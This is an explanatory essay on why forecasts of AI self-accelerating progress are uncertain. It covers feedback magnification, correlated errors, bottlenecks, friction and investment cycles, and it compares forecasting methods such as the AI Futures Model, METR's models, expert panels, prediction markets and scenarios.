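The last column has a singularity at year 5, but the AI has only stopped making mistakes on these particular tasks. Ord compares this to the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 mathematical description of a black hole, which became infinite at the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from his coordinates.

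METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the last column. An AI with an infinite horizon could do the kinds of task in METR's tests perfectly, at any length. It might still be poor at creative work or learning from experience, and another AI might solve harder problems with much less compute. A time horizon that grows faster than exponentially is therefore weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion than it seems.

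Less extreme choices of scale can also change the apparent shape of growth. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise of 100 points a year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. That progress is linear in rating points and exponential in odds, so either description is right. Epoch AI's capabilities index has the same ambiguity, because equal steps on it multiply the odds of a right answer by equal factors. A logarithmic scale can't hide a true singularity, though, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

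Even effective compute might be too narrow a measure. Recent AI progress has relied heavily on training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that, with current methods, AI might remain worse than people at work that no program can grade, even with unlimited effective compute.

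## Why is the combined effect harder to predict than any single trend?

Small errors in forecasting each feedback loop can add up to a large error in forecasting their combined effect, because feedback magnifies errors and errors about different trends often point in the same direction. The loops also change as they run, so even a careful measurement from last year may no longer be accurate.

### How feedback magnifies small errors

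Suppose an improvement in AI leads, through all the loops together, to a further improvement f times as large. That one leads to another f times its own size, and so on. If f is below 1, the total is

1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f)

If f is 0.8, the total is 5. An estimate of f within 0.1 of the true value would be very good by the standards of this field, but the total could still be anywhere from 3.3 (if f is 0.7) to 10 (if f is 0.9). That range extends much further above 5 than below it.

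Estimates of this feedback in AI are rough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index leads to about 0.56 points of further improvement, which leads to more improvement in turn, for an eventual total of about 2.3 points. That assumes returns to research of 1. If they are 1.5, which is well within the published range, the 0.56 rises to 0.84 and the total to about 6.

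Climate scientists have struggled with the same formula for decades. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C if nothing else changed. But warming also alters clouds, melts ice that reflects sunlight, and adds water vapour that traps more heat. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) set out to explain why the range of estimates for the eventual warming had stayed so wide. The usual range of 2 to 4.5°C corresponds to an f of 0.41 to 0.73.

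In one group of climate models, the feedback factor f is 0.09 for ice and snow, 0.22 for clouds, and 0.31 for water vapour and a related change in how temperature falls with height. Each acting alone, these feedbacks would add about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5°C, or roughly 1°C in all. Their combined f is 0.62, which adds 2°C, so adding up their separate effects would miss half of the warming they cause together.

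Roe and Baker also show that a small error in f is multiplied by about G² in the total, where G is the total itself. If feedback triples the warming, errors in f grow about ninefold. A typical set of climate models gives an f of 0.65, with a 95% range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9. The central value corresponds to 3.4°C of warming, and the range corresponds to 2°C to more than 12°C.

Measuring feedbacks more precisely helps less than one might expect. If the estimate of total climate feedback, f, is centred on 0.65, halving its standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 leaves the chance of between 4.5 and 8°C of warming at about 18%. An error in a weak feedback affects the forecast as much as an equal error in a strong one. Clouds added the most uncertainty to the climate models, although water vapour had the larger effect. For AI, the most important loop to measure may also be a fairly weak one that nobody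 has studied well.

In 1979 the meteorologist Jule Charney suggested a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for climate sensitivity, and it lasted some 40 years, according to Carbon Brief's *Why low end climate sensitivity can now be ruled out*. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) narrowed it to 2.6 to 3.9°C, with a probability of 66%. This was possible mainly because three largely independent kinds of evidence agreed: studies of the feedbacks themselves, the historical record of warming, and traces of ancient climates.

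AI forecasters have no equivalent of ancient climates, since no earlier technology has gone through these loops. The comparison also fails because Roe and Baker treat an f of 1 or more as physically impossible, whereas for AI an f of 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, beyond which the formula no longer applies. They also estimate that f would change by only 0.01 to 0.02 as the Earth warms, but for AI it could change a great deal within a few years, because it depends on how much of the work AI does.

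The biggest difference from the climate case is timing. Roe and Baker calculate the final warming, however long it takes, but an AI forecast for 2032 needs to include only the feedback cycles that finish by then.

| f | Total after 3 trips | Total after 6 trips | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 10 |

After three trips around a loop, the difference in total effect between an f of 0.7 and an f of 0.9 is still fairly small, so a slow loop's effect over a few years is easier to forecast than its eventual total. This helps most with chips, where a project like OpenAI's Jalapeño takes about three years and only a couple of trips can finish by 2032. By contrast, a three-month software loop could go around six times in 18 months.

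### Errors that go the same way

Suppose a forecaster predicts compute and algorithmic efficiency for 2031, each with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or about a factor of three. Effective compute is the product of the two, so its uncertainty on a logarithmic scale is

joint spread = √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. The last column of the table assumes that the errors follow a bell curve on that scale.

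| Correlation | Joint spread (orders of magnitude) | As a factor | Chance that the true value is at least 10 times the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0.32 | 2.1 | under 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.71 | 5.1 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 8.9 | 15% |

A tenfold surprise is nearly twice as likely when errors have a correlation of 0.8 as when they are independent. The gap widens as more trends enter the forecast. Four trends with the same individual uncertainty have a joint spread of a factor of 10 if their errors are independent, and a factor of about 70 if the correlation is 0.8.

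Growth in compute and progress in algorithms are likely to be positively correlated. The same investors pay for chips and for researchers, so a loss of confidence would slow both. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If the best algorithms only improve results in larger training runs, a shortage of compute would also limit the benefits of research.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of that last problem, in which capability depends on training compute T and the quality of algorithms A as follows:

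C = min(A, T) × T

If A is larger than T, capability equals T², and better algorithms add nothing until more chips arrive. A forecaster who overestimated compute by a factor of three would then overestimate capability by a factor of nine. Real algorithms probably depend less strongly on scale, but anyone who treats errors in compute and algorithms as independent assumes there is no such dependence.

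Some errors in estimates of individual trends cancel when the trends are combined. Researchers usually can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate it as the part of AI's improvement that compute doesn't explain. If a lab used twice as much compute as researchers believe, they will overestimate its efficiency by a factor of two, but their estimate of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by efficiency, will still be right. Similarly, climate scientists usually combine the feedbacks from water vapour and from the change of temperature with height, because the errors in the two tend to offset each other.

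Forecasting effective compute is safer than forecasting the separate contributions of chips and algorithms, as long as both keep growing at their usual rates. If spending on chips stalls, the forecast depends heavily on how much past progress came from chips. A forecaster who credited too much of it to algorithms would expect progress to continue when it would actually slow down.

### Bottlenecks that move

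So far f has been a single number, but AI is much better at some parts of AI research than at others. Cunningham and colleagues think this will probably produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's compute use tenfold, the total falls from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold cut lowers the total only to 50.5, a further gain of 9%. Improving this process alone can't more than double overall efficiency.

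Before the spurt, a 1% gain in the process that AI can improve makes training as a whole 0.5% more efficient. After that process has improved tenfold, another 1% gain makes training only 0.09% more efficient. The feedback measured at the start of the spurt is therefore more than five times as strong as the feedback after the tenfold improvement. If AI then learned to improve the other process too, a new spurt could begin, but the earlier measurements would be of little help in predicting when.

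A spurt of progress can also end because the process AI is improving has little room to improve. If the programs that run a model's calculations already use 50% of a chip's theoretical speed, AI can at most double their speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check results with little compute, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model architecture takes much more compute, but architectures may have far more room for improvement.

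Different shortages can limit different loops. By May 2026, memory for AI chips was in short supply, while OpenAI was short of electricity rather than money. A forecast that correctly predicted chip factories' capacity could still have been wrong about the number of chips running. Each loop also has its own lead time, so one shortage may take months to relieve and the next may take years.

Another of their models separates narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the software loop to accelerate. AI could become extremely good at writing fast code and proving theorems while remaining mediocre at running a business. The software loop would then speed up, but with much less new revenue to pay for chips, the economic loop could lag far behind.

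Some evidence supports this split. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

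The gap between narrow and broad capabilities may not last, though. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to improve test scores might discover a way for models to learn from very little data during use. Broad capabilities could then catch up quickly. A forecaster would need to predict both how wide the gap becomes and whether one discovery will close it.

### Evidence from a time of weak loops

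Weak feedback is hard to detect in data. Suppose algorithmic efficiency would grow 3-fold a year without any help from AI. On a logarithmic scale, feedback multiplies that growth rate by 1/(1 − f), so an f of 0.1 would eventually raise it to 3.4-fold a year. Published estimates of the actual rate range from about 2.5-fold to 10-fold, which is too wide a range to detect such a small difference. With an f of 0.8, the same formula gives 3⁵, or 243-fold a year, unless growth reaches some limit first.

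Most of the data on research returns come from years when f was close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues think that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the benefit is still rising, their average of 9% per index point is a poor estimate of the gain from the next point.

The usual method of estimating returns to research, which divides growth in efficiency by growth in research effort, has the same weakness. It works when both have been growing steadily. Cunningham and colleagues consider that a reasonable assumption for the past, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to accelerate its own development. The method would therefore be unreliable by the time the data showed a strong feedback loop.

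There is even less evidence about how the loops affect one another. Software research has relied on better chips for decades, so researchers can study that link. AI's help with chip design was too small to matter much until recently, and the best public example is a single chip, Jalapeño. But in models with several loops, the explosion threshold depends on both effects, so an accurate estimate of one can't make up for a guess about the other.

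More years of data will help, although no amount of growth data can show how short the loops will eventually get. Information from inside the labs could help sooner. Lab spending on running AI for research should rise first as the software loop strengthens, but Cunningham and colleagues found no figures for it.

### Loops that slow progress

Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that the faster AI advances and spreads, the more friction it meets, which slows it down again. The essay often discusses *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within a few years, but the argument applies to forecasts of very fast progress in general.

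Compute is one source of friction, because companies have to order chips and power years ahead, so the supply in any given year is roughly fixed. As AI becomes more useful, more of that supply goes to customers and less remains for research. If agents can work on tasks twice as long and people use them twice as often, demand for compute quadruples. Leicht doubts that efficiency gains can keep up, partly because customers with important work will want the best model rather than a cheaper one.

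Leicht also expects trouble inside the companies. A research lab that has to become one of the world's largest businesses within two years needs people for marketing, legal work and customer support, and may lose the culture that made it inventive. Leicht considers this the weakest of the effects. Public backlash could be stronger, because people have less time to adapt when change is fast. Weavers who suddenly lost their work to machines rose up violently, while farming was automated slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs.

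In the formula, such frictions count as negative feedback. If the loops that speed up progress have a combined f of 0.8 and the frictions contribute −0.3, the net f is 0.5 and the total falls from 5 to 2. An error of 0.1 either way in the net f then gives a range of 1.7 to 2.5, instead of 3.3 to 10 without friction. Friction would make AI more predictable if anyone knew how strong it was, but if its contribution could be anything from 0 to −0.6, the total could be anything from 5 down to 1.25.

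Events in 2026 show that local opposition can stop data centre projects, but not that it can stop enough of them to slow the overall buildout much. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American projects stopped by local opposition in the first three months of the year. In November, data centres lost 40 of 41 local votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). But the projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry now spends on AI in a year.

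Governments can act much more suddenly. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer within hours, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. They were back by the start of July, so the effect on a five-year forecast is tiny. But a smooth curve leaves out sudden orders like this one, and a longer shutdown could have cut the revenue that pays for Anthropic's next chips.

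A company might also keep its best model to itself. This would free chips for research, which would speed up the software loop. Leicht thinks the company couldn't do this for long, because investors putting in sums comparable to a large share of a country's GDP will want to see what AI does in the real world. The decision could thus speed up progress for a year but slow it later.

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations adapt. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They don't regard such delays as permanent, since regulators could find faster ways to test drugs. The length of the delays therefore depends partly on whether people decide to shorten them, which makes it harder to forecast.

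So far, friction hasn't stopped the acceleration inside the labs. METR found in October that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in one quarter. Leicht was sceptical that AI would speed up research so much, and concedes that anyone who believes in a software-driven explosion may not find the argument persuasive. The frictions seem more likely to slow the economic and energy loops, which need customers, land and permits, than to slow research a lab does on chips it already owns.

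### Booms and busts

AI investment could swing between too much and too little, because companies order factories and power plants during a shortage and receive them years later, when demand may have changed. A thermostat with a long delay causes similar swings in a room's temperature, because it leaves the heating on too long, then off too long.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models this problem mathematically. The basic version of the model includes the supply of a product, the demand for it and the investment in it. Investment rises when supply meets demand, and supply rises with investment. The market settles down if investment responds weakly, but if the response exceeds a critical strength, supply and demand rise and fall in regular cycles indefinitely, with no outside shock.

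They then connected ten technologies, each with five neighbours on average. When one technology grows, it enlarges the market for its neighbours, much as better chips enlarge the market for AI software. In one run, the network settled into a steady state. When they made growth spread between technologies five times as fast, and left the response of investment unchanged, the network went through irregular booms and busts instead. Two runs whose starting demand differed by only 0.01 soon diverged. Successive booms and busts tended to get larger until demand collapsed to zero.

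The same change can therefore have opposite effects in different versions of the model. Faster spreading between technologies makes growth last longer and go further when the model leaves out investment, but it can destabilise the whole market when investment is included. A forecaster who studied only the technologies would have thought the extra links between them were helpful.

Roman and Bertolotti chose their parameters to illustrate kinds of behaviour, not to match the AI industry. Their closest comparison with real data is with the market for non-fungible tokens, digital collectibles that are traded much more speculatively than chips. Their model also leaves out AI that does research. The model is good evidence that linked technologies can produce irregular cycles without bad luck or bad policy, but it is no evidence that AI will go through such a cycle in a particular year, such as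 2029.

Research might also go in cycles. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy in which existing knowledge makes new ideas harder to find and old knowledge gradually becomes obsolete. If the first effect is strong enough, new ideas can become so hard to find after a burst of discoveries that they no longer replace the obsolete ones. Knowledge then falls below its long-run path, which makes discovery easier, and knowledge overshoots again. The proof covers a special case, and the researchers call their numerical examples a theoretical stress test. Still, nearly every model of AI progress includes diminishing returns, usually as something that slows growth gently rather than causing cycles.

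### How people misjudge feedback

People find feedback difficult to predict even when they can see all the relevant numbers. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked participants to continue series such as a pollution index that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index should be around 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to answer below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help, and faster growth made the errors worse.

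Delays cause a different mistake. John Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) reports an experiment with the "beer distribution game", in which four players act as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewery. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight for the rest of the game. Orders and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Players who ran short kept ordering more, forgetting what was already on its way, and ended up with far too much. Teams' costs averaged about ten times those of a simple benchmark strategy. Many players blamed wild swings in customer demand, although demand had changed only once.

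Practice helps only a little. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets* (1993), Mark Paich and Sterman had participants manage a new product in a simulated market several times. The participants' results improved with experience, but stronger feedback hurt them as much in later rounds as in earlier ones.

Professional forecasters can avoid the first mistake with a spreadsheet, so the pollution index experiment applies more to the public than to Epoch AI. But they still have to choose how strong each feedback is, often by intuition. The executives who order chips, memory and power plants face much the same task as players of the beer game, with delays of years instead of weeks. Their mistakes cause gluts and shortages that a forecast will miss if it assumes sensible orders.

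### The case for smooth trends

AI forecasts may still be useful despite these interactions, because totals have often grown smoothly while the trends beneath them changed. In the data that Roman and Bertolotti use, processor clock speeds and single-thread speeds stopped growing or grew much more slowly, but the number of transistors on a chip kept rising on much the same path because manufacturers added more cores. Training compute grew 4- to 5-fold a year from 2010 even as developers moved from small image classifiers to large language models. Cunningham and colleagues call the historical rate of algorithmic progress "smooth, steady".

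Totals can be smooth partly because researchers and investors move to another method when one stops improving. Many small advances also average out. If a year's progress is the sum of 25 independent advances of similar size, its relative uncertainty is a fifth of that for each advance. Errors about compute and efficiency also partly cancel, for example when researchers estimate one from the other. Extending the trend in the total might therefore give a better forecast than modelling every loop.

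The smoothness of past trends is a strong argument for extrapolating them a year or two ahead. It is a weaker argument for the early 2030s, partly because those trends needed ever larger inputs. Keeping transistor counts growing at the same rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. AI trends have relied on compute that grew several-fold a year, and spending can't keep rising at that pace for another decade unless the economy grows much faster.

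It also matters which measure a forecaster picks. A forecast made in 2000 would have been fairly accurate for transistor counts but wrong for clock speed. Nobody knows yet which of these a capabilities index will resemble.

AI's own trends haven't been straight either. METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2023, and GPT-6 Astra apparently managed week-long tasks more than a year ahead of the older trend. This was a moderate speedup rather than an explosion, and a forecaster who used the more recent trend would have been closer than one who used the older trend.

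Slower growth in compute would bend the trend down, while AI's growing share of the research would bend it up. The trend would stay straight into the early 2030s only if these two large changes happened to cancel, and nothing in the models suggests that they will.

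## How do forecasters handle this uncertainty?

Forecasters who don't trust straight-line extrapolation can simulate thousands of possible futures, survey a panel, track betting markets, or work out what would happen if one uncertain condition were met. These methods differ in how much of the interaction between feedback loops they include.

### Simulation over uncertain inputs

To run a simulation, a forecaster needs a model of AI progress and a range for each uncertain input, such as growth in compute or the returns to research. The computer draws one value from each range, runs the model and records when AI reaches some milestone. It repeats this thousands of times. If 4,000 of 10,000 runs reach the milestone by 2032, the forecast is a 40% chance.

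Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of 2023 was an early attempt to cover several such loops. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson started from the human brain to guess how much effective compute it would take to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can. He also guessed how much less it would take to automate 20% of tasks, a quantity much like the FLOP gap in *GATE*. As effective compute rises from the lower level to the higher one, AI gradually takes over software and hardware research, which raises effective compute further.

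With Davidson's preferred inputs, the model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than those inputs assumed, and using newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. *GATE*, which sets its training requirement the same way, gives 2034 with its median inputs.

The main weakness is that the estimate of how much compute training requires is a guess based on the brain. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a thousandfold error in that guess moves the forecast date by about two and a half years. If spending on chips stops rising and effective compute grows only 4.5-fold a year, the same error moves the date by more than four and a half years.

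### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, bases its model on benchmark trends instead of comparisons with the brain. The first of the model's three stages ends when AI could replace a leading lab's entire coding staff. To estimate when that will happen, the December 2025 version extrapolates the trend in METR's time horizons, then adjusts for growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

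The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them. It ends with a "superhuman AI researcher" that makes human researchers obsolete. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or progress stalls until more compute is available. With median inputs, better taste alone doesn't keep progress accelerating, because each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the runs, the doublings get shorter.

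The resulting dates span decades. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, put the median for full coding automation in mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the assumption about whether horizon doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that this assumption could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo found that assuming a plain exponential trend delayed full coding automation by five years, to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, brought it back to 2030.

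Changes to the model itself can matter as much as its inputs. The group had used an earlier model for its scenario *AI 2027*. With median inputs, that model predicted an AI better than a lab's best programmers in January 2027, and the new one predicted the same thing in December 2031. The AI Futures Project traced the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
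|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| New estimates of other inputs, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower growth in a leading lab's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

The two-year item came partly from an unnoticed mistake: the old model implicitly assumed that software never gets harder to improve. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI would help. Drawing random inputs can't reveal errors like these, because every run contains them. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) shows how quickly a model can change for such reasons. Lifland's median was 2027 in one version (80% range 2025 to 2039) and 2029 in a revision a month later (2026 to 2052).

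For the early 2030s, a bigger problem is that the new model covers only the software loop. Compute grows along a path that the forecaster enters in advance, so AI in the model can't speed up chip research, chip production or the economy. Its creators correct for this with rough judgements. Lifland raised the chance of getting from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, largely because of the missing loops. Brendan Halstead, who joined later, put a random cap of two, five or ten years, or no cap, on the time from automated coding to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

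METR built a simpler model, with 8 inputs instead of 33. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research by about 2032. A small model is easier to understand and less likely to fit noise, but it includes fewer of the factors that might change a trend. Choosing between the two models depends on whether the extra detail comes from data or from guesses. In the larger model, it comes partly from data and partly, its creators say, from intuition.

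### What happened when new evidence arrived

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date full coding automation. One extends the revenue of the leading AI company. The other extends coding uplift, U, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. If U − 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months remaining = doubling time × log₂((U needed − 1) / (U now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift (U) was 2, that an uplift of 20 would be enough, and that U − 1 doubled every five months. On those estimates, uplift would reach 20 in 21 months, in May 2028. Kokotajlo's lower bound for current uplift was 1.04, from a METR study of programmers, and starting there gives 44 months, or spring 2030. Nobody knows the current uplift well, so this method has a large built-in error.

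Forecasts based on time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods feed into the same model and the same few people guessed the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

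Three months later, METR's report on the doubled pace at Anthropic tentatively attributed 80% of the current speedup to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale). Even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

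The forecasters filtered the simulation by discarding every run that didn't match the new evidence and looking at what the remaining runs predicted. They also tried several simple extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping runs with a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much each capability point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
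| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Trend in how much faster staff say they work | mid-2028 |

When the runs also had to match a slower speedup in May 2026, they gave later dates than the February forecast. Overall, Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

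Filtering is a sensible way to learn from evidence if the model is sound. But when fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 remain, the result depends on the extreme ends of the input ranges, which people usually choose with the least care. Having so few runs left might also mean that the model has an error that every remaining run shares. Lifland and colleagues looked for such errors and came to no strong conclusions.

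The evidence used for the filter is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4-fold if other labs' models are included. If AI were still responsible for 80% of a 1.4-fold speedup, its contribution would be only about 1.3-fold, which is much less surprising. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

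Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts the speedup but argues that evidence about automating AI research isn't evidence about the step from there to AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think it needs data from outside AI research, and METR's findings don't bear on whether it does. Tadepalli also thinks growth in experimental compute probably caused part of the speedup.

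*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from capability scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI saw in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at METR's recent pace, so if the gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecasts without refuting them. But Naam finds that the gap grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, dates extrapolated from benchmarks will become less and less accurate.

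In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small changes in acceleration can move such dates a lot. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. The METR finding is a good reason to move dates earlier, but it can't support a forecast precise to the month.

### Panels of experts and superforecasters

A panel replaces the explicit model with the judgement of many people, who can consider politics, investors' moods and other factors that are hard to put into an equation. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of forecasting on general questions, earned for example by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Five of the eight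 experts had a relevant higher degree or had done research in machine learning.

For the main question, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

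METR describes this as a threefold acceleration, meaning three years of normal progress in each year. If effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, it would have to grow about 3,400-fold (15³) each year for two years. The last two-year period that counts starts in January 2027. The doubling of pace that METR found at Anthropic wouldn't be enough, even if it applied to the whole field and lasted until the end of 2028.

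The panel also answered the question under several conditions. If tests showed that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would get that good, and much less about what would happen afterwards. Both thought that physical compute was unlikely to speed up much, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely source of acceleration.

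Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving in a single year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. Superforecasters pointed to physical barriers, and the time it takes to build power plants supports their view on energy, at least for the next few years.

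With only 18 participants, a few different answers could have changed these medians. Some participants' explanations suggested that they had understood the question differently than intended. The superforecasters' general record may also not carry over to AI, since Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that they had underestimated recent progress the most.

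Even in a large survey, the wording of a question can change the forecast. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for AI being able to take over every occupation. An AI that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were framed.

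The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger panel that answers new questions every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers the panel's fourth wave, with questions on AI research, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the construction of very large data centres. Unlike a single survey, a continuing panel can show how opinion shifts after an event. But separate medians for each loop don't show how forecasters think the loops are related. If a panel gives a 30% chance to rapid chip growth and a 30% chance to automated research, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 30%.

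### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 50 cents suggests a probability of about 50%, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price. The AI Futures Project cited a combined estimate from Metaculus and Manifold of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Metaculus collects and scores forecasts instead of running a market, and Manifold's market uses play money.

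Real-money prediction markets are less reliable for distant events because traders could earn interest on their money elsewhere. At 4% a year, a dollar due in nine years is worth about 70 cents today. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening by the end of 2035. A "yes" contract, which pays a dollar if it happens, is worth 63 cents now, and a "no" contract is worth 7 cents. Traders therefore have reason to buy "yes" only if it costs less than 63 cents, and to bet against the event only if "yes" costs more than 93 cents. Between those prices, nobody has a reason to trade, so the market could stay at 65% or at 90%. Paying interest on deposits reduces this problem.

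A prediction market contract on AGI needs a definition that traders trust someone to apply fairly many years later. Winning a bet on an intelligence explosion may be worth little if the explosion makes everyone rich, or if it causes a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to collect. Markets are more useful for questions that will be settled within a year or two, such as a company's revenue or the size of its largest data centre. Forecasters can use those prices as inputs to longer-term forecasts.

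### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast assumes that something uncertain happens and predicts what comes next. For example, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated that a slowdown in compute would delay AI's ability to complete month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. People who disagree about how likely the slowdown is can still use the result.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that compute growth slows after 2028. She gives a 40% chance that AI will run its own research by 2032 if that happens, and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Her overall probability is

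0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 56%

If new spending plans then convince her that a slowdown has only a 30% chance, she changes that one number and gets 68%.

A conditional forecast needs a specific condition. "If compute growth slows" covers two cases that lead to quite different forecasts for 2032. Growth might slow because investors find AI disappointing, in which case progress is probably slow for other reasons too. It might also slow because factories can't keep up with demand for a very useful product.

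Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that AI will progress as fast as is technically feasible, a condition readers can overlook. Before that, some of its forecasters allowed for government action and others didn't. Its current dates are therefore too early as predictions of what will actually happen, unless the chance of a deliberate slowdown is close to zero.

### Detailed scenarios

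A scenario is a long chain of conditions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback to describe one possible future. They wrote it one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, then scrapped the complete draft and started again. They later added a second, more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises.

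When feedback loops interact, writing a scenario has an advantage over drawing separate trend lines because contradictions are harder to hide. Someone forecasting only research speed can ignore where the chips come from, but someone writing a scenario has to make sure there are enough chips, money and electricity in the same month. They also have to describe how governments react.

The disadvantage is that a complete scenario can't be more probable than its least likely step, and is usually much less probable. If eight steps each have an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones happened, the whole scenario has a 17% chance. Every added detail lowers that number, even though details tend to make a story more convincing.

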